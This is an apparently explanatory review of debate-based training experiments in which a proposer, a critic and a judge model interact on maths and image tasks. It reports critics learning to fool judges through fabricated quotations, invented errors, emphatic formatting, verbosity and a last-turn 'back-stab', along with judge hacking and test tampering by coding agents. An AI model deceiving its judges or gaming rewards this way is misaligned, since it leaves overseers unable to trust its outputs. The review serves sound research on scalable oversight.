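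These tricks carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The policy trained on reference answers scored much better on its training problems than on the validation problems, while the policies rewarded by a judge had a much smaller gap. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the gap grew a lot for the reference-answer policy but only a little for the baseline. They suggest that a judge makes much the same errors from one problem to the next, whereas each problem needs different mathematics. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a policy a trick that works on almost all problems.

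With a critic, the proposer did not show the same hacking late in training, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. An invented endorsement from Bob presumably does little to persuade a judge that then reads Bob's actual critique.

Some of those critiques were good. In one example, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression, and it had set a key quantity to the lowest value its formula seemed to allow. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that no three positive numbers could produce that value. The judge checked the point at length and correctly rejected the solution. In another example, the critic objected to how a correct solution handled a special case, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

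Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Under its default prompt, the critic was supposed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Under an alternative prompt, it was supposed to give the strongest evidence against every solution. Both prompts led to the same behavior, because the critic was rewarded only for votes against the proposer. Besides pointing out real gaps, it learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem were real or complex. These complaints sometimes won it a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

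### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues add in their post that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. A critic that always wins leaves the proposer with almost no reward whether its answer is right or wrong, so the proposer has nothing to learn from. Kenton and colleagues attribute the wins to verbosity bias, the judge's tendency to favor longer text. They think debate training with current models will lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. A concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems also produced a critic that won with spurious objections.

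Giving the proposer and critic equal skill and opposite rewards was evidently not enough to match their effort. The critic can adapt its attack to the finished solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack the critic makes. In a two-turn debate, the critic also has the last word. Kenton and colleagues see some merit in this imbalance because it forces the proposer to present an overwhelmingly convincing solution, but that benefit disappears if the critic can win against any solution.

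Their remedy was to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to its private reasoning. Training and peak accuracy were similar under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues did not test limits above 150 words, so it is unclear how much longer critiques could be before the balance fails.

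*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured similar biases in the closely related Gemini 2.5 Flash. When one of two answers was longer but no better, the model preferred the longer one more often, by 24 percentage points. When one answer used markdown, the markup that produces bold type and lists, and the other gave the same content as plain prose, the margin was 72 points in favor of markdown. The study's two human annotators barely shared this preference for markdown. These were comparisons of whole answers, not critiques, but if Flash Lite has similar biases, a word limit addresses only the length bias, the weaker of the two.

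Limiting length can also cause new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a reward model and added a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither the added confidence nor the loss of accuracy occurred without the penalty. Optimization had shifted from one superficial feature, length, to another, confidence. A similar shift might explain why the critic wrote so emphatically, although substitution would predict the most emphasis under the tightest limit, and the critic became more emphatic when it had more room.

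More directly, the limit will also let some wrong solutions survive because the critic lacks the space to refute them. A hundred words may be enough to say that a value is impossible, but not to explain a subtle error to a judge that is weaker at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues hope that better protocols or stronger judges will eventually make such tight limits unnecessary.

### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

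Kenton and colleagues also tested whether extra turns matter more when the judge cannot solve the problems alone. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and capping its written evaluation at fifty words. Both the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy then held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to the level reached with the standard judge and a critique alone. A rebuttal had not helped the standard judge in preliminary runs, because its performance was already steady.

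The handicapped judge with a rebuttal started from a lower MCC than the standard judge with a critique, but their MCCs fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, although a lower level slows learning.

The debates became worse. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and it used bold type and capitals for emphasis. When it did have a valid point, it was nearly always about a copying mistake. The critic easily swayed the judge when there was no rebuttal. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when the proposer gave a rebuttal, even though the rebuttal used the same capitals and accusations.

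In one of these exchanges, the critic named no error and only urged the judge to examine a particular derivative closely. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge rightly accepted the solution. Without the reply, a weak judge might have remained suspicious of a correct step. The fabricated quotations are simpler to address because a program could check each one against the solution, as a program did with the story in the hidden-story experiment.

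### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested prompts that told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution so that the final answer would be wrong but convincing. At first the proposer obeyed, often clumsily, and sometimes mentioned in its visible solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training gradually overcame the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as in the corresponding ordinary runs. This also happened without a critic, so the recovery does not depend on debate. When a judge usually recognizes correct answers, solving the problem is evidently the easier way to win. As in the ordinary runs, adding a critic raised peak accuracy and the judge remained more reliable.

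With the handicapped judge, they then told the critic to mislead as well, by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. The critic invented arithmetic errors, the judge believed many of them, and training did not correct this. The judge's MCC fell, but the proposer's accuracy peaked at roughly the same level as in debates with ordinary prompts. The proposer can apparently learn from a fairly noisy reward, as long as right answers still win more often than wrong ones.

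As Kenton and colleagues say, this is a mild test. A prompt is probably much easier to override than a goal a model acquired in earlier training. Models that were already misaligned could also collude to fool the judge, and the method relies on starting from models that don't collude.

### What did not work

Kenton and colleagues expected that showing the judge two attempts at the same problem would help, because a correct solution might expose an incorrect one. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser 0. The policy hacked this pairwise comparison, mentioned earlier, faster than it hacked the baseline. The judge chose partly for reasons other than correctness, and the comparison trained the policy toward those preferences more efficiently. It also gives a full reward to one solution even when both are wrong.

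In another attempt, the proposer had to write short, numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and later fell further. Kenton and colleagues speculate that keeping to the format left the proposer less capacity for the mathematics.

Preliminary debates with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and some did worse. The same was true of debates that allowed a draw. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer, but another group's study, which used best-of-N instead of training, found that optimizing the critic adds little. Still, the proposer can learn which errors a frozen critic misses, just as it learns which ones the judge misses.

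The researchers also trained two critics with the proposer frozen. They used the reference answers to train one to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded the other when the judge reached the correct verdict, which meant supporting right solutions as well as refuting wrong ones, and it improved only slowly. The policy could therefore recognize wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge of what was wrong with them. The judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or arguments may change them too rarely. Either problem would limit how much any critic can contribute, and would also make exploiting the judge's blind spots more rewarding relative to explaining real errors.

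### Training costs and limits

Training with a critic took more steps to reach peak performance. The proposer and critic share one set of weights, so learning to criticize may interfere with learning to solve problems. Using separate models would double the memory needed. Adding a critic also makes the software more complex and the training harder to manage. Kenton and colleagues do not report how much extra computing time or money this required in total.

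The experiment covers one kind of task, with one private dataset and one pair of models. The judge and the policy have similar designs and training data, so the capability gap between them may not resemble the gap between a person and a far more capable system. Kenton and colleagues also do not know exactly why the critic kept the judge reliable, or why accuracy stopped short of the ceiling.

When a judge rules only on the final answer, finding an error in the solution isn't enough, because a flawed solution can still end in the right number. The judge also has to work out the answer independently. That removes part of the advantage debate is supposed to have, which is that checking one disputed step is easier than solving the whole problem. In one published verdict, the judge correctly rejected a wrong answer of 1,024, but largely by attempting the problem itself. It miscalculated an eighth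 root and asserted that 1,024 was the known answer to a competition problem before correcting its arithmetic.

The main safety benefit that Kenton and colleagues hope for is also untested. A coding agent that earns reward by tampering with its tests might come to disregard its users' intentions more generally, and a critic that exposed the tampering could prevent this. Kenton and colleagues would like to try debate on such tasks, where correctness is partly a matter of judgment, and suggest using a more powerful model as a stand-in for ground truth. That model would need checking too, because the policy in the writing experiment described earlier also learned to fool its gold-standard judge.

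## When the critic learns to win with false objections

The critic in the DeepMind experiment stayed useful only under a word limit. In a concurrent 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions, but the proposer still kept improving at mathematics. The judge's verdicts can therefore become less accurate while the proposer's solutions become more accurate.

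### Propose, critique, decide

The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a public collection of competition problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, played both the proposer and the critic. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the same Qwen model in another.

In the two-turn game, the proposer writes a solution, the critic responds, and the judge decides whether the solution is valid. The four-turn game adds a rebuttal by the proposer and a final response by the critic. For comparison, the researchers also trained the proposer on the known answers, which they expected to work best, and by consultancy, which they expected to work worst.

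Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate finished between consultancy and training on the known answers, as the researchers had hoped. With the Qwen judge, the four methods finished close together, probably because that judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start. Debate's lead over consultancy is tentative because the results come from a single random seed and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

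Meanwhile, the Llama judge's accuracy in the four-turn run fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge declined in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

### How the critic won

The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. It repeatedly called solutions incomplete or below the standard of a proof, whatever their merits. The debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth, but it evidently did not prevent these objections, which the researchers call spurious critiques.

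The extra turns in the four-turn game were supposed to expose bad objections, but the critic also learned a way around them, which the researchers call a back-stab. It first agreed that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. Then it declared the solution wrong in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

The researchers attribute the critic's false objections to two features of the game. The critic always speaks last, and it earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution, so it has no reason to be honest about a correct one. They expect the same behavior with other models and tasks, since neither feature depends on Qwen, Llama or mathematics.

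Critics probably gain more from false objections when the problems are easy. If nine solutions in ten are right, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most one debate in ten. If it also objects to every correct solution and persuades the judge to reject a third of them, it wins three more.

A false objection can persuade the judge even when the solution is wrong. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate with best-of-N instead of training, published two critiques of the same faulty program, which was supposed to calculate how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree. The weaker critique contained no counterexample, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In the stronger one, the critic considered a tree with a center and two neighbors and said that the right answer was 4 and the program's answer was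 6. This brought the judge's estimate down to zero.

The right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbor and four more, on average, to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the program, but it was persuaded by incorrect arithmetic. A judge that misses this mistake could presumably accept the same kind of argument against a correct program. On another problem, even a critic selected as the best of ten could not find a working counterexample, and selecting for winning critiques made the proposer less accurate.

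### Why the proposer still improved

A solution's reward matters only relative to the rewards of other solutions to the same problem. The MATH researchers ran eight debates on each problem and subtracted the average proposer reward from each proposer's reward. Critiques that lower all eight rewards equally therefore have no effect on what the proposer learns.

Suppose nine solutions in ten are right, and the reward is the judge's chance of accepting the solution:

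| Invented case | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge's accuracy | Right solution's reward minus the average | Wrong solution's reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild critiques | 90% | 60% | 85% | +0.03 | −0.27 |
| Harsh critiques that hurt all solutions equally | 35% | 5% | 41% | +0.03 | −0.27 |
| Harsh critiques that hurt right solutions more | 10% | 20% | 17% | −0.01 | +0.09 |
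| Judge rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Harsh critiques that hurt all solutions equally cut the judge's accuracy from 85% to 41%, yet the proposer's training favors right solutions exactly as much as it did with mild critiques. Accuracy falls so far because most solutions are right, so rejecting more of everything adds many errors and removes few. The judge's MCC, the correlation between its verdicts and correctness, also falls, from 0.27 to 0.19. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, this would be reward hacking even though it doesn't harm the proposer's training.

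Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the general rule. They define

$$J = \Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{right}) - \Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

In Rad and colleagues' theoretical model, accuracy rises when $J$ is positive, drifts when it is zero, and falls when it is negative. A judge that rejects 90% of right solutions can still improve the proposer, provided it rejects even more of the wrong ones. When they corrupted the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, its accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative, as predicted.

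Many training algorithms also divide each reward by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards. The average gap between right and wrong solutions is then $J/\sigma$. In the table, $J$ is 0.30 both with mild critiques and with harsh ones that hurt all solutions equally. But if each reward is a single yes-or-no verdict, the harsh critiques shrink the gap from 0.89 to 0.64, so training would be slower but still go in the right direction.

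This is probably why the proposer in the MATH experiment kept improving, although the researchers did not test the explanation. They observed only that the proposer still had an incentive to write the best solution it could, even when the judge would probably reject that solution. Arcadia Alignment similarly argues that the proposer can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the verdicts are informative on average.

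### When the proposer stops learning

Training has the opposite of its intended effect if the critic's objections hurt correct solutions more than wrong ones, as in the third row of the table. This could happen if the critic practices mostly on correct solutions and learns the objections that work best against them.

Learning also stops if the judge rejects every solution, as it nearly did in the DeepMind runs without a word limit. Brown, Kirch and colleagues describe the same problem in their study of models that resist training. They avoided it with an algorithm that still discourages the model's answers when every answer in a group fails. The failed answers in their study really were wrong, but if a critic has fooled the judge, the same algorithm would also discourage correct solutions.

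The signal can fade well before the judge rejects everything. If the judge answers only yes or no and accepts each solution with 2% probability, it rejects all eight solutions to a problem about 85% of the time, which leaves the algorithm nothing to compare.

A positive $J$ may also be too small to help within a realistic amount of training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on simple programming problems and randomly reversed the test results for some groups of solutions. The average test score fell by less than one percentage point when they reversed 20% of the groups and by about two points at 30%, but it dropped substantially at 40%. At that rate, the grader passes right solutions 60% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time, so $J$ is still 0.20 and, in theory, the model should eventually have caught up.

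Brown and colleagues saw a similar delay. They fine-tuned a critic to accept a liar's claims about health, then rewarded it for catching the lies. Some judges penalized the critic only part of the time when it accepted a lie. Catching the lie was always the best policy, but the weaker the judge, the further the critic lagged behind one that had never learned to accept the liar's claims. Even with a perfect judge, it caught only about 74% of the lies after 6,380 steps, while the other critic caught nearly 90%.

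Rad and colleagues' rule also treats all wrong solutions as equally likely to pass, but real judges' errors are less random than that. Suppose the judge accepts 35% of right solutions and 5% of most wrong ones, but 50% of a rare kind of wrong solution that sounds authoritative. $J$ is positive at first, but training will make the rare kind more common, as happened with the rare output in the earlier three-output example.

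Experiments with model judges support this concern. In the programming experiment, replacing the tests with a 30-billion-parameter judge lowered the model's best score from 0.900 to 0.871, and a 4-billion-parameter judge lowered it to 0.704. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and could not separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. Brown and colleagues found that their critic learned slightly less from model judges than from artificial judges that caught the same share of lies at random. They suspect that a model judge keeps missing the same lies, so the critic can keep accepting those lies without penalty.

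### Whether the critic's honesty matters

Like the DeepMind team, the MATH researchers consider it defensible to tolerate a dishonest critic as long as the solutions improve.

On tasks without known answers, trainers would see the proposer win less and less often but would not know whether its solutions were getting worse or the critic was getting better at winning with false objections. To find out, they would need a sample of problems with known answers, and they should check whether both the solutions and the verdicts on that sample are correct.

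Self-play also trains one set of weights for both roles, and the model keeps what it learned while writing the critic's text even when that text is discarded. After training, the prosecutors in the Old Bailey experiment fabricated more in two unrelated games, so bluffing might also spread beyond the critic's role. Neither debate experiment tested for this.

### Possible repairs

The MATH researchers suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Suppose the critic gets 1 for a rejection and nothing for an acceptance, and that a bluff, or false objection, succeeds 60% of the time and is exposed by the proposer 20% of the time. The penalty must be greater than 3 to make bluffing worse than conceding. Someone also has to decide which critiques are spurious. If the same weak judge decides, the proposer can learn to make true objections look spurious,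 and a large penalty would then train the critic not to raise them. Using an external validator, as *RLAC* does, avoids this problem but works only for claims the validator can check.

They also suggest that both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic can't tailor its last statement to the proposer's. The critic could still save its attack for that statement, so the back-stab would probably remain possible unless the rules also banned new objections at the end. Another option is to make the critic name its own answer.

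Longer debates do not reliably fix the problem either. Brown and colleagues trained the same family of Qwen models in debates on multiple-choice questions, starting from a version they had taught to answer incorrectly. The proposer recovered most of its accuracy on ordinary questions, but slightly more slowly in longer debates.

A critic that is never trained cannot learn new ways to mislead the judge. In Arcadia Alignment's tests on 28 programming, visual-puzzle and formal-proof problems, adding an ordinary prompted critic improved the choice of solutions, but optimizing the critic made no clear difference. In a follow-up, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over them, which makes the reward less noisy, and little came from picking the most damaging critique. Averaging also gives less weight to a single persuasive falsehood. However, best-of-N is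 a weaker form of optimization than training, and frozen critics did not help in the DeepMind experiment.

The MATH researchers doubt that such patches would ever make the game robust, because subtler failures may appear each time they fix one. Prover–estimator debate, a more thorough redesign, has also had problems. In it, one player splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The first player then picks the smaller claim whose estimate it judges most wrong, and the process continues until a trusted checker can settle what remains. In theory, this stops a dishonest player from hiding an error in a part that is too hard to check.

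Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game on the same collection of story questions used in the hidden-story experiment. They matched the rewards to the theory as closely as they could, but the players either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the game rewards at equilibrium and what gradual training can reach. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and some could not reliably state a valid probability, so stronger models might do better.

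### Why the DeepMind result was different

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions well. They think this is why the researchers handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (somewhat under 600 words). The DeepMind problems left room to improve at both solving and criticizing. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and updated all of the models' weights.

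This account is plausible, since a critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find. But it is incomplete, because DeepMind's own critic also took over when its critiques had no length limit. The MATH critic's 768-token cap also covered its visible text, but it allowed several times as many words as DeepMind's limits of 50 to 150. Running the MATH experiment with a 100-word limit would help show how much of the difference comes from the limit and how much from the task.

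## Equal search budgets and costlier criticism: an image-classification test

A 2026 experiment on image classification avoids most of the differences that make the DeepMind and MATH critics hard to compare. The researchers gave every protocol the same amount of search and had a program compute the players' moves, so neither side could lose because of poor training. They also tested one of the suggested fixes for spurious critiques, requiring the critic to name its own answer.

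### Four cells out of 36

The experiment is an improved version of the 2018 pixel game. The researchers divide a picture into 36 cells and show the judge, a small neural network, only four of them. The judge must decide which of ten classes the picture belongs to, such as which handwritten digit it shows. The proposer sees the whole picture, names a class and chooses cells to support it. In consultancy, the proposer chooses all four cells. In two-turn debate, the proposer chooses two and then the critic chooses two. In four-turn debate, they take turns choosing one cell at a time.

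The researchers used six image datasets: the original and "whitened" versions of MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). Whitening gives all ten classes in a collection the same average and the same pattern of variation, so a simple linear classifier does no better than chance.

On the original digits, the judge is right 60.6% of the time when given four random cells, while a network given the whole image is right 99.2% of the time. The researchers then searched for the four cells that made the judge most confident in that network's answer. With those cells, the judge also reached 99.2%, and on every other dataset it came within 2.3 percentage points of the whole-image network. Four well-chosen cells therefore contain enough information for the judge, and the experiment tests whether a protocol gives the players a reason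 to choose them.

The researchers measure how often the proposer names the right class (selection accuracy) and how often the judge's favorite class is right (judge accuracy). They treat selection accuracy as the main measure because, as in the DeepMind experiment, developers would use only the proposer's answer after training.

There are only 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36, so with a frozen judge, a program can score all of them and work out perfect play for both sides. This is impossible with arguments in prose. It would also be too slow for a judge that changes throughout training, so in that case the researchers allowed each protocol 1,296 judge evaluations per picture. A consultant compares 1,296 random sets of four cells. In two-turn debate, the proposer considers 36 pairs of cells and the critic considers 36 replies to each, or $36^2 = 1{,}296$ combinations. In four-turn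 debate, the players consider six cells at each turn, or $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations.

Experiments with language models rarely equalize search in this way, although the amount of search can affect accuracy as much as the protocol does. In one of the image runs, a consultant that compared 1,296 sets of cells was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 73.6% for one that compared 324 sets. That three-point gain is larger than the 2.1 points the critic added to peak accuracy in the DeepMind experiment. If one protocol had received four times as much search, it could have looked better for that reason alone.

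### A dial for optimization pressure

The researchers used quantilizers to vary how hard the players try to win. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed these in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $\gamma$, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each is. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top share $q$, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. With $q = 1$ it behaves like the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

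The advantage of this method over other ways of weakening an agent is a guarantee about hidden costs. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. If $c$ is any cost that is never negative, including one that the score leaves out, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

An agent that picks from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times as much harm, on average, as one that samples from the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, whereas hard optimization might leave only bad apples to choose from.

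Suppose that 59 of the 58,905 sets of cells, about one in a thousand, would fool the judge, and that these sets also get the highest scores. A maximizer shows the judge one of them every time. A player that picks at random from the top 10% shows one about 1% of the time, and a player that picks at random from the top 1% shows one about 10% of the time.

Quantilizing has drawbacks as a general safety measure. Its guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The harm that the guarantee allows can multiply with each choice, so two picks from the top 10% may do up to 100 times as much harm as two from the base distribution. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimization is unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because the limit restricts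 useful planning along with reward hacking.

In the image experiment, quantilizing served mainly as a measuring device. The base distribution gave every set of cells the same probability. For each class $c$, the program found the $k$ sets of cells most favorable to it, here called $M_k(c)$, and the consultant named the class with the highest average score over those sets:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m \in M_k(c)} J(c \mid m).$$

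The consultant then showed the judge one of the $k$ sets at random. The consultant is strongest at $k = 1$, while at $k = 58{,}905$ it does no selecting and averages the judge's opinion over every possible set. In debate, the players similarly chose each move at random from their best few. The researchers did not randomize the choice of class, because a proposer that picked classes at random would be right only about one time in ten.

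These weakened players are an imperfect stand-in for less capable ones. Unlike any person, each player chooses its moves partly at random but still predicts the later moves perfectly, including how random they will be.

### Stronger players against a frozen judge

As the consultant grew stronger, its selection accuracy fell on all six datasets, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly level. Under perfect play, it was between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the accuracy of the consultant that did no selecting.

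| Dataset | Consultant that selects nothing | Strongest consultant | Two-turn debate, perfect play | Debate's best result at any strength | Network that sees the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 90.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 75.4% | 97.0% |
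| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.5% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 44.9% | 69.6% |

At full strength, debate beats consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points. Debate also did better in an earlier run of a similar game on the digits, in *my personal research agenda version 1*, where it recovered about 95% of the full-image accuracy compared with about 90% for consultancy. These gaps are weaker support for having an opponent than they look, because a consultant that selects nothing does almost as well as debate. Even debate's best result at any strength, with both players equally strong, beat that consultant by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six datasets.

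The consultant that selects nothing does so well because averaging cancels many of the judge's random errors. On the original digits, one random set of cells gives 60.6% accuracy, but averaging over all the sets gives 93.5%. This also makes the 2018 result from Irving and colleagues less impressive. They found that debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% when the judge saw four pixels, but they compared it only with a single random selection of pixels, not with a lone advocate or an average over many selections.

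The two largest drops, both about 22 points, are on whitened datasets, which are somewhat artificial. Whitening a picture required knowing its true class, even in the test set, so the whitened pictures may contain traces of the label. This would explain why the full-image network does better on whitened clothing (97.0%) than on ordinary clothing (90.5%). On the three original datasets, the consultant lost between 3.1 and 8.2 points, which is a better guide to how much harm selection does on natural pictures.

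### The opponent as a restraint

The researchers conclude that, with a frozen judge, the opponent acts mainly as a regularizer, which keeps optimization away from extreme choices. In this game, those are rare sets of cells that make the judge confident in a wrong class.

Suppose the picture shows a 4. The judge's confidence in "4" averages 0.60 over all sets of cells and reaches 0.97 on the best one. Its confidence in "9" averages only 0.15 but reaches 0.99 on a few unusual sets. (In the 2018 game, a 4 was especially easy to pass off as a 9.) A consultant strong enough to find those sets names 9. In debate, the proposer chooses only half the cells, and the critic can choose the rest so that confidence in "9" falls to 0.05. If the critic can lower confidence in "4" only to 0.40, the proposer does better to name 4. A consultant that averaged over all the sets would also name 4, even without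 an opponent.

If the complexity argument described earlier had held here, debate should have done much better than the average of the judge's own opinions and closed much of the gap to the full-image network. On whitened clothing, debate closed at most 2.9 points of the 24.5-point gap.

As in the DeepMind experiment, a restraint is still useful, because finding a consultant's best setting requires the true labels, while debate did fairly well at every strength. In the image game, though, a trainer could get most of the benefit with less computation by averaging over random cells. Another judge trained on random cells reached 64.4% on whitened clothing when the researchers averaged over 256 sets and 64.6% with all 58,905, so the averaging needs little computation.

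Judge accuracy behaved differently from selection accuracy. On five of the six datasets, the judge became more accurate as the consultant grew stronger and found more informative cells, then less accurate once the consultant began to exploit the judge. Accuracy peaked when the consultant was 78 to 95% of the way to full strength. On the original digits, the judge kept improving until the consultant reached full strength. Some optimization pressure therefore helps the judge even in a game where it never improves the consultant's own answers.

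The two measures also diverged when the players had unequal strength. A stronger critic made the proposer's answers slightly more accurate in nearly every case but made the judge less accurate. The MATH experiment showed a similar split, but the cause is simpler here, because the critic chooses half the evidence to lower the judge's confidence, which leaves the judge with less useful information. The researchers suggest giving the proposer three cells and the critic one to test whether a less destructive critic would be enough.

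### Three ways to score the critic

Criticism is easy for a critic that only has to lower the judge's confidence, because it never has to defend anything. The researchers compared this rule with two others that require the critic to name a class. Let $J(a)$ be the judge's confidence in the proposer's class after the judge sees the four cells, and $J(b)$ its confidence in the critic's class. The proposer tries to maximize the payoff, and the critic tries to minimize it.

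With a pure critic, the payoff is $J(a)$. The critic can win by making the picture look unclear, even if no other class fits it better. The judge may then have too little confidence in a correct answer.

When the critic must name a rival class before anyone reveals a cell, the payoff is $J(a) - J(b)$. The critic can no longer win just by casting doubt on the proposer's class, because it has to make its own class look better. But the rules also let the critic name the same class as the proposer. The payoff is then $J(a) - J(a) = 0$ whichever cells the players reveal, so neither has any reason to reveal useful ones. A critic that expects to lose with every other class will name the proposer's class.

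When the critic names its class only after the last cell, it will choose whichever class the judge then favors most, so the payoff is

$$J(a) - \max_b J(b).$$

This is zero if the class the judge rates highest is the proposer's class, and negative otherwise. The critic can still agree with the proposer, but it can't cancel the contest in advance.

Suppose the proposer correctly claims that a picture shows a 7, and can steer the game toward clear or murky cells. After seeing clear cells, the judge has a confidence of 0.80 in "7" and 0.15 in "1". After seeing murky cells, it has a confidence of 0.30 in "7" and 0.45 in "1".

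| Rule and critic's choice | Payoff with clear cells | Payoff with murky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Pure critic | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Rival named first, critic says "1" | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| Rival named first, critic says "7" | 0 | 0 |
| Rival named last | 0 | −0.15 |

If the critic has to choose first and expects clear cells, it says "7" to avoid losing by 0.65, and the proposer then gains nothing by showing clear cells. If the critic chooses last, the proposer would lose 0.15 by showing murky cells, so it has a reason to show clear ones. But once its class is ahead, the proposer gains nothing by widening the lead, so it has no reason to prefer a confidence of 0.80 to a narrow lead.

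Letting the critic choose last may also make lying easier, because the critic can pick whichever class best fits the cells. In the four-pixel version of the 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, the honest player won 85.2% of the time when the liar had to commit to a class in advance, but only 59.7% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

Forbidding the critic from naming the proposer's class would be simpler. That is easy with ten digits, but the researchers consider it unworkable for open-ended questions, where nobody can reliably measure whether two answers really differ. The opposite-argument check has the same problem because it needs a rival answer that is more than a rewording of the original.

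### Training the judge on the games it judges

The frozen judge had learned from random cells, so it treated cells that a player chose strategically as if they were random. In a second set of runs, the researchers trained the judge on the cells that the players showed it. At each step, the program computed the players' best moves against the current judge, and the judge then learned from the true label of the resulting game. Only the judge had weights to update, so the two sides could not get stuck in a cycle of adapting to each other.

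Irving and colleagues had warned that training the judge along with the agents would be a particularly bad test of debate, since this training requires knowing the truth that debate is supposed to supply. The researchers agree that the protocol is unrealistic, but they used it to test the theory, which assumes a judge limited only by computing power. If debate helps only when the judge fails to account for how the evidence was selected, it is not working for the reason the theory gives.

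They trained 13 judges on each reported dataset: one for consultancy, and one for each combination of the three scoring rules, two or four turns, and a normal or "shuffled" version. In the shuffled version, which serves as a control, the judge saw the selected cells without knowing which player had revealed each one. Comparing a judge with its control therefore shows how much it helps to know who revealed what.

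At first, the judge did not know which class the proposer had named. These are the results on the original digits:

| Protocol | Judge accuracy | Judge accuracy, shuffled control | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | | |
| Pure critic, two turns | 92.3% | 87.0% | 92.6% |
| Pure critic, four turns | 85.2% | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| Rival named first, two turns | 58.4% | 57.9% | 93.8% |
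| Rival named first, four turns | 58.6% | 57.8% | 88.6% |
| Rival named last, two turns | 87.8% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Rival named last, four turns | 81.4% | 72.5% | 84.6% |

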